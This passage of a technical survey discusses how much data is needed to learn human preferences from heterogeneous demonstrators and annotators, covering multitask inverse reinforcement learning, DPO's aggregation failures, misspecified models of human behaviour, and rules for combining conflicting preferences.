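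Different sets of components can produce the same rewards. For example, we can replace speed and safety with their sum and difference, and adjust each driver's weights to keep every reward the same. The data can therefore at best determine the set of rewards that the components can produce together, so a component the learner finds needn't be a motive that any driver would recognise.

If the learner already knows the five components, the rates above apply with five features instead of 100. Reaching a 5% return gap then takes about 500 trajectories per person instead of 10,000, which cuts the total for 1,000 people from 10 million to 500,000. But the learner usually has to find the components from the same demonstrations, and counting parameters doesn't show how much data that takes.

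The number of parameters is a guide to how many samples are needed, but it doesn't prove a bound. The feasible set in the junction example had only one unknown number but required 1,000 expert samples, and choosing between two value functions could require 10,000 trajectories. The count also doesn't reflect how informative the data are. If no trip passes through fog, the learner can't estimate a driver's weight on speed in fog, even though that weight is only one parameter. If all 1,000 people care equally about comfort, their trips may not reveal comfort as a separate component.

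### How many experts it takes to find what they share

*Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound for a related problem, in which the experts share part of their policies instead of components of their rewards. Each expert has his own task, drawn at random from a population of tasks. The tasks have the same states and actions, but their rewards and transitions may differ. A shared representation φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, and each expert's policy is a linear rule applied to that list. If the experts are drivers and the states are camera images, φ might extract the positions of the other cars, and each driver's linear rule would determine how he reacts to them.

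The learner first looks for the representation that works best for all the recorded experts together, fitting a separate linear rule to each of them. For a new expert it keeps this representation and fits only the linear rule. Let |Φ| be the number of candidate representations, |A| the number of actions, H the length of a trajectory, and R a limit on the size of the lists. Apart from constants, the learner needs

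H⁴R²·log|Φ| / ε² experts to find the representation, and

H⁴R²·|A| / ε² demonstrations from each of them and from the new expert.

The number of experts must also be at least of order H⁴·log(1/δ)/ε². Learning the new task from scratch would take the larger of the two amounts of demonstrations, all from the new expert. Sharing therefore makes it possible to learn the difficult part of the problem, which depends on log|Φ|, from the earlier experts instead of the new one.

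If log|Φ| is 1,000 and there are ten actions, the new expert has to supply only about a hundredth as many demonstrations as it otherwise would. With a million candidate representations, log|Φ| is only about 14, and the saving almost disappears. Arora and colleagues call such comparisons qualitative, because the two upper bounds being compared may both be loose. The absolute numbers are also discouraging. With H = 10, R = 1, ε = 0.5 and log|Φ| = 1,000, the formulas give 40 million experts with 400,000 demonstrations each, leaving out constant factors.

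The guarantee also assumes that the experts are deterministic and that a single representation suits them all. If the best representation fits them only approximately, an error remains that grows with H². The guarantee holds only on average over new experts from the same population, so the learner may do much worse at imitating someone with unusual habits. It also doesn't carry over directly to experts who share reward components, because a small change in how a driver weights them can change his route completely. People whose rewards share five components may therefore have policies with no simple representation in common.

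In experiments with up to 16 experts, more experts always helped. One task was to find the combination of a lock despite distracting information, and another was to make a simulated swimmer move at a given velocity. On the swimmer task, a shared representation learned from only two or four experts helped at first, but learning from scratch did better once the new task had enough demonstrations. The shared representation was poor, and the learner kept it fixed, so more data from the new expert could not improve it.

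### Learning what people in general want

A learner can also share information across experts without assuming that a few components explain everyone. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) treat each demonstrator's reward as a draw from an unknown population of rewards. The learner starts with a broad belief about the population. Each demonstration updates its beliefs about that person's reward and about the population, and so indirectly about everyone else's reward.

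In a simplified version with normal distributions, the learner has found that drivers' weights on speed average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new driver's few trips suggest a weight of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.2. The best combined estimate is 0.56, because the population is more informative than those few trips. With 16 times as many trips, the standard error falls to 0.05, and the estimate rises to 0.74 if the trips still suggest 0.8. This kind of sharing therefore helps most when each person supplies little data, but that is also when it pulls unusual people most strongly towards the average. Unlike a badly chosen set of components, the population average matters less as the person's own data accumulate.

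Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe two ways of linking a person's reward to their behaviour. One assumes that people choose better actions more often, with an unknown degree of randomness. The other starts from a belief about how close to optimal the demonstrator is. The learner first infers which policies could have produced the demonstration, then gives more weight to rewards under which those policies are close to optimal. They find the second way more natural because it is easier to judge roughly how good a driver is than to choose a formula for the driver's mistakes.

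The researchers tested the approach on random decision problems with 20 different tasks and demonstrations of 50 steps each. A model that assumed one common reward could still find policies that outperformed the demonstrators, but it slowly got worse as demonstrations accumulated. The hierarchical model did better, and its advantage grew. The test suited the hierarchical model because the rewards were drawn from the kind of population it assumes. The researchers also proved a bound on the number of samples in one of their methods, but these samples are random draws made during the computation, so the bound doesn't show how many demonstrations are needed.

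## What this means for learning human preferences from behaviour

A system that learns preferences from the public could have data from millions of people, most of whom leave only a few records. People who would act alike in every state count as one expert, so the amount of data needed depends on the number of kinds of behaviour, not the number of people.

### Common kinds and rare ones

Suppose 1,000 people use the 1,000 states of the running example equally and disagree only in the same 50 states, so their records for the other 950 can be pooled. If the people fall into 20 kinds and each person's kind is known, learning requires about 143,000 transitions in total, or 143 per person. If every person is a different kind, it requires about 3.75 million, or 3,750 per person.

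Usually the learner has to work out each person's kind from these same records. If people spend 5% of their time in the 50 states, only about seven of the 143 transitions help. The learner has 20 kinds to tell apart and, as with the short trips earlier, seven choices are usually enough to separate two kinds with very different habits, but often not two with similar ones.

Rare kinds of people take the longest to learn. To meet the sufficient condition of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, each kind must supply about 7,360 transitions to cover the 50 states. A kind that supplies 5% of the data reaches this when the total is about 147,000, and one that supplies 0.1% reaches it at 7.36 million. If someone with ordinary aims has few records, the learner can use data from similar people once it has identified them, but this hardly helps with someone whose aims are unusual, because almost nobody is similar.

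One person can also behave in several ways, like a commuter who hurries on weekdays and dawdles on Sundays. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* uses observations at each step, such as the current state, to infer which reward the person is following.

### One reward for everyone, one per person, or a few shared ones

Work on training language models from human preferences usually assumes that everyone wants the same thing. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes how researchers merge the annotators' choices by majority vote or by combining their rankings, then fit one reward. Merging lets all the data go into a single estimate, works without knowing who supplied them, and gives a usable result even for a person with no records. If people differ only slightly, as the like-minded teachers do, merging loses little. One answer for everyone may even be desirable.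 *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) mentions cases where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

When users have different preferences, a program that doesn't know which user it is choosing for will make some errors that more data can't prevent. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) illustrates this with a game in which a program chooses between two answers for a randomly drawn user. If 60% of users prefer the first answer, a program that must choose before it knows the user can satisfy at most 60% of them. More data would make the estimate of that percentage more precise, but wouldn't raise the limit. The program could satisfy everyone if it chose after learning who the user was.

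Learning a separate reward for each person avoids this error. It keeps unusual aims from being averaged away and doesn't require deciding in advance how many types of people exist. But each person then has to supply enough data alone. For a reward with 100 features, the earlier bound required 10,000 trajectories per person for a return gap of 5%. Real datasets often have far less data per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites a dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. Learning separate rewards also gives no prediction for people outside the dataset.

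Types or shared components are a compromise between these two strategies. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) separates constraints that everyone obeys from reward weights that differ between groups. The learner can then use every driver's trips to learn that nobody drives on the pavement, but only the careful drivers' trips to learn how much careful drivers value safety. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to the reward models used to train language models. Each user's model differs from a common starting point along a few directions that all the users share. Users gain more from this sharing when their preferences are more alike.

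This approach has the best chance of working with a few dozen records per person, but only if the chosen structure fits. If someone's aims don't match any of the types or components, more data from that person will not remove the error.

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need the number of types in advance. It trains a neural network to place trajectories with similar dynamics close together, links each trajectory to its neighbours, and divides the resulting graph into groups. It then infers a reward for each group. In the paper's experiments, the method grouped trajectories and learned rewards better than Ess-InfoGAIL, which needs the number of groups in advance. However, grouping by behaviour has a drawback for learning values, because the drivers with and without a trailer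 would probably end up in different groups and receive different rewards, although they want the same thing.

### Annotators who choose between two answers

Developers of language models often collect choices instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same request and pick one. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person who values one answer more than another by u picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βu)), where β measures how consistently people choose. With β = 1, a person picks the answer they value more 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3.

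Shirali and colleagues show how a single reward can go wrong when annotators disagree. In their example, three equally common types of reader judge summaries of different lengths.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value. Yet it wins 50.3% of comparisons with the short one, because two types slightly prefer it and only one type strongly prefers the short summary. It beats the long summary by the same margin. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Shirali and colleagues prove that with enough data, DPO favours answers according to how often they win, so it favours the medium summary. Similar reasoning applies to RLHF.

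The merged choices here favour a poor compromise because each annotator's vote counts equally, however strong the preference behind it. Merging demonstrations caused the opposite mistake in the earlier three-action example, where the clone missed a good compromise because neither expert had demonstrated it.

How often an answer wins also depends on what it competes with. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third answer among the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses how DPO ranks the other two, even with unlimited data. One of the two beats the third answer 57% of the time and the other 52%, so using the third answer more often favours the one that beats it more often. The choice of comparisons therefore influences the result, much as the experts' routes determine their weight in a merged clone.

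Anonymous choices don't contain enough information to estimate each answer's average value, which would be the obvious remedy. The medium summary would also win 50.3% of comparisons with the short one if all readers had the same very slight preference for it. The medium summary would then have the higher average value, but with the three types, the short one does. A researcher who sees only one choice per person can't distinguish the two populations, however many people take part.

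Asking each person twice would help distinguish readers who share the same slight preference from a mix of the three types, because the first group would repeat their answers about half the time and the second about 71% of the time. Similarly, with unlabelled demonstrations, we could tell which actions came from the same driver by looking at whole trips, but not at isolated transitions.

Aiyer and Shao calculate how many times each person must compare the same pair of language models on the same task before a learner can rank the models by their average value to users. This number grows like log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' averages on a scale from 0 to 1, and no method can avoid this growth. A natural approach is to estimate each person's strength of preference, cap the estimate at the largest possible value, and average the results. This approach can need on the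 order of 1/Δ² repeated comparisons, because the cap biases the average.

One of their better methods uses the harmonic numbers H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If a person picks an answer W times out of d, the answer scores (H_W − H_(d−W))/β. In the summary example, with unlimited readers and β = 1, the average score still favours the medium summary if each reader chooses once or twice, but correctly favours the short one if each reader chooses three or more times. The margin at three choices is only about 0.004, so the learner would need very many readers to detect it.

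This method generally needs a number of separate combinations of user and task that grows roughly as 1/Δ². If the gap Δ is ten times smaller, it needs about a hundred times as many combinations but only a few more repeats of each. The result assumes that everyone is equally consistent, that the learner knows how consistent they are, and that repeated choices are independent. The last assumption may fail if people remember their previous answer.

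DPO-like methods have a limitation even when the annotators' types are known. Shirali and colleagues construct a training objective for these methods that leads to the right policy if every type judges every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no consistent objective of this kind can use the rest. If 20 types each choose at random between two nearly equal answers, they all agree about twice in a million pairs. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average the models, which takes more training and storage. With less information, pairing each choice with another by the same annotator can still improve on DPO, but the result is only approximate.

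Some of the conclusions about demonstrations therefore also apply to choices: merging can cause a permanent error, each type must supply data on the points where it differs, and several records from the same person are more useful than the same number from strangers. The figures do not apply, because the 73,600 transitions in the running example reflect errors that build up over a journey and states that the expert rarely visits, and a single choice between two answers involves neither. Annotators can also judge answers that nobody would have written, so an experimenter can ask about a compromise that no demonstration would show.

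### Values, beliefs, skill and circumstances

Suppose two drivers always take a detour to avoid a dangerous junction, and both count the detour as a loss of 1. The first counts a crash at the junction as a loss of 110 and thinks the chance of one is 1%. The second counts a crash as a loss of 27.5 and thinks the chance is 4%. Both expect to lose 1.1 by crossing, so they behave identically, although the first minds a crash four times as much. More records of the same trips would never reveal this difference, but a known change in beliefs would. If someone convinced both drivers that the chance is 2%, their expected losses would become 2.2 and 0.55, and only the first would still take the detour.

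In a post in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans discuss what happens when the learner's model of people is wrong. For example, someone might walk to a café without knowing it has closed. A learner that assumes people know everything relevant will infer that this person wanted a walk rather than a drink.

In another simulation, a learner watches Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last day. One version of the learner assumes that she acts optimally apart from random mistakes. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, since an optimal planner would do it on the first day or never. Another version allows that she may give too much weight to immediate costs, and it never assigns a high probability to that conclusion. When Alice finally does the task, the first version attributes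 her whole behaviour to randomness and returns to roughly its original estimate. Observing 1,000 people who procrastinate like Alice would not correct its assumption, and before the deadline it would assign an even higher probability to the wrong conclusion.

A wrong model can also predict very well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring jobs predicts 99% of the days correctly. Its mistake becomes visible only when a shortcut to the goal appears and the model predicts that the person will ignore it. Long records of one person would help, but internet companies mostly have short snapshots of many people. It is hard to tell from such snapshots whether two people have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan.

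Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a smoker who would continue to smoke even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across many hypothetical situations, so even unlimited data would favour it. They think he may instead be addicted or in denial. Whether the learner is wrong depends on what "values" means. Its conclusion is acceptable if Bob's values are whatever he would choose, but if they are what he would choose after careful reflection, judging the conclusion requires evidence about reflection, which ordinary behaviour rarely provides.

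Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, study mathematically which wrong assumptions about behaviour are harmless. They compare three standard models of behaviour, assuming unlimited data. The model in which people always act optimally is very sensitive to error. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better actions more often, tolerates at least moderate errors. The maximum causal entropy model, in which people maximise return plus a bonus for randomness, falls in between.

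None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how the environment works. For example, suppose a driver chooses a benefit of 1 now over a stop that would bring a benefit two steps later. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 infers that the later benefit is worth at most 1.23 to him. If his discount factor is really 0.5, that benefit could be worth as much as 4.

These results don't mean that every small mistake has serious consequences. Skalse and Abate count a learned reward as correct only if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, in a stricter version, ranks all policies in the same order. A reward that fails this test might still lead to nearly the right behaviour. They suggest measuring the distance between the learned and true rewards instead, which would show how much harm a given mistake does.

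Differences in skill raise similar problems. The method of Poiani and colleagues needed an expert known to be optimal, whereas *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers a set of possible rewards from several imperfect people. Any such method must assume something about how imperfect people are, because if a person may be arbitrarily bad at pursuing goals, their behaviour is compatible with any goal.

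For pairwise choices, *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates a common reward and a reliability between −1 and 1 for each worker. A worker's choices depend on the difference in reward between the two answers, multiplied by the worker's reliability. A worker with a reliability of zero picks at random. A worker with a reliability of −1 tends to pick the worse answer, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions. But someone who understands the task and wants the opposite of everyone else would make the same choices. Collecting more labels can't distinguish these two people, although asking them for their reasons might.

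### What researchers can check with real people

In a simulation, researchers know the true rewards and can compare them with the learned ones. With real people, they can usually check only predictions or whether the results look plausible. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses separate tests for the two situations. Its prediction test compares how well three rewards predict each user's held-out choices: the user's own learned reward, that of another user chosen at random, and a single reward for the whole population. If a user's own reward predicts no better than another user's, personalizing the reward has not improved prediction.

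To test identification, the paper uses synthetic users whose true rewards are known, and counts how often a learned reward is closer to the right user's true reward than to any other user's. A method can pass the prediction test and still fail this one. For example, if every short answer in the data is also polite, a reward for brevity and a reward for politeness predict the same choices, but training on them would produce very different language models.

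Studies of real behaviour show that researchers can fit such models to people, but give weaker evidence about what those people want. *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (Likmeta and colleagues, 2021) applies IRL to highway driving, Twitter use and water releases from Lake Como. In the study of student types mentioned near the start, Yang and colleagues (2020) described each student's situation with 17 discrete features. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* criticises this approach because it can't handle large, continuous sets of states. Both studies, like the one on migrating storks, lack a record of the true rewards to compare with the inferred ones.

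Surveys can at least show that the choice of method matters with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided the respondents by political leaning and estimated a reward for each group. When they ranked the four possible answers by how often each would win, the third answer came first, although each group ranked it only second or third. When they ranked the answers by average reward, "not at all likely" came first. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the winner under the first method. They chose this question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

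### Combining preferences that conflict

A learner that recovered everyone's reward exactly would still need a rule for acting on all of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, lists several possible goals, including the average reward, a separate result for each subgroup or person, and a compromise that is robust to disagreement. Even behaviour that shows what people want can't show which of these goals is right.

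It also doesn't determine some of the numbers that a rule would need. In the earlier example with the lorry, pulling in ahead was worth 0.86 to the fast driver and 0.44 to the careful one, while waiting was worth 0.36 and 0.84. Suppose both are passengers in the same self-driving car. Going ahead has a higher total value than waiting, 1.30 compared with 1.20, and it also leaves the worse-off passenger with more, 0.44 instead of 0.36.

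Adding 1 to both of the fast driver's values would change none of his choices, so the learner can't tell from them whether to add it. Going ahead would still have the higher total, but the worse-off passenger would now do better if the car waited, with 0.84 instead of 0.44. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum gives the same ranking for every set of rewards compatible with people's choices.

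A sum depends on the scale of each person's values. If we double both of the careful driver's values, he still prefers to wait, but the totals become 1.74 for going ahead and 2.04 for waiting, so waiting has the higher total. To decide whose preferences are stronger, the learner needs a further assumption, for example that everyone is equally consistent. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a paper about a robot that acts for several people with different goals, assumes in one of its models that each person's values for the available options add up to 1. This gives people equal influence in one sense, but it is a moral choice about how to compare them, not something the learner has observed.

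People who know that a robot will combine their preferences also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a robot imitates the average of two people's trips. One person spends 20% of a trip on scenic roads, and the other wants the robot to spend 50%. The second person can get this by demonstrating 80%. The paper tests a similar strategy in a small simulated grid, where the robot fits one reward to a trajectory from each of two people. The second person did best by being honest when their preferences overlapped, but when they did not, a misleading trajectory served that person better than an honest one.

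Better inference can't remove this incentive. Using a theorem by Gibbard from voting theory, the paper shows that almost every deterministic rule for combining demonstrations creates it if people care mainly about what the robot does afterwards. The exceptions are rules that allow only two outcomes or let one person decide alone. But unlike voters, people have to live through their own demonstrations. Someone who exaggerates his preferences in 100 demonstrations may have to take 100 trips on roads he dislikes. Asking for more demonstrations can therefore make people more honest as well as reduce the statistical error, unless the robot will act for so long afterwards that the unpleasant trips seem trivial.

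*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) learns the rewards and their weights in separate steps. It first infers one reward from each expert's labelled demonstrations. It then asks one person to compare pairs of trajectories, uses the answers to weight the rewards, and trains a policy on the weighted sum. It chooses pairs whose comparison should rule out as many of the remaining weightings as possible.

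Setting the weights takes little data because each reward has only one. In a simulated emergency, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six people and fight a fire. The researchers supplied a reward for fighting the fire and 50 demonstrations of rescuing people. After 25 simulated answers that put rescues first, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps fighting the fire. A method that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps on the fire, but it had neither the demonstrations nor the firefighting reward.

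In another test, two sets of demonstrations had different aims, but both avoided breaking vases. The simulated judge always preferred trajectories with more broken vases, yet the trained agent still learned to break fewer, because no weighting of the two rewards favoured breaking them. Agreement among the experts can therefore protect against a malicious judge. If even one expert had liked breaking vases, however, the judge could have given that expert's reward all the weight.

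The method also depends on the judge's consistency. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the agent's behaviour moved sharply away from the intended trade-off. All these tests used simulated experts and judges. Peschl and colleagues doubt that learning a separate reward for each expert would be feasible with large real datasets, and suggest learning one for each type of behaviour instead. They acknowledge that no technical method can settle which values an agent should have. In *MORAL*, the people who supply the demonstrations and those who answer the questions make that decision.
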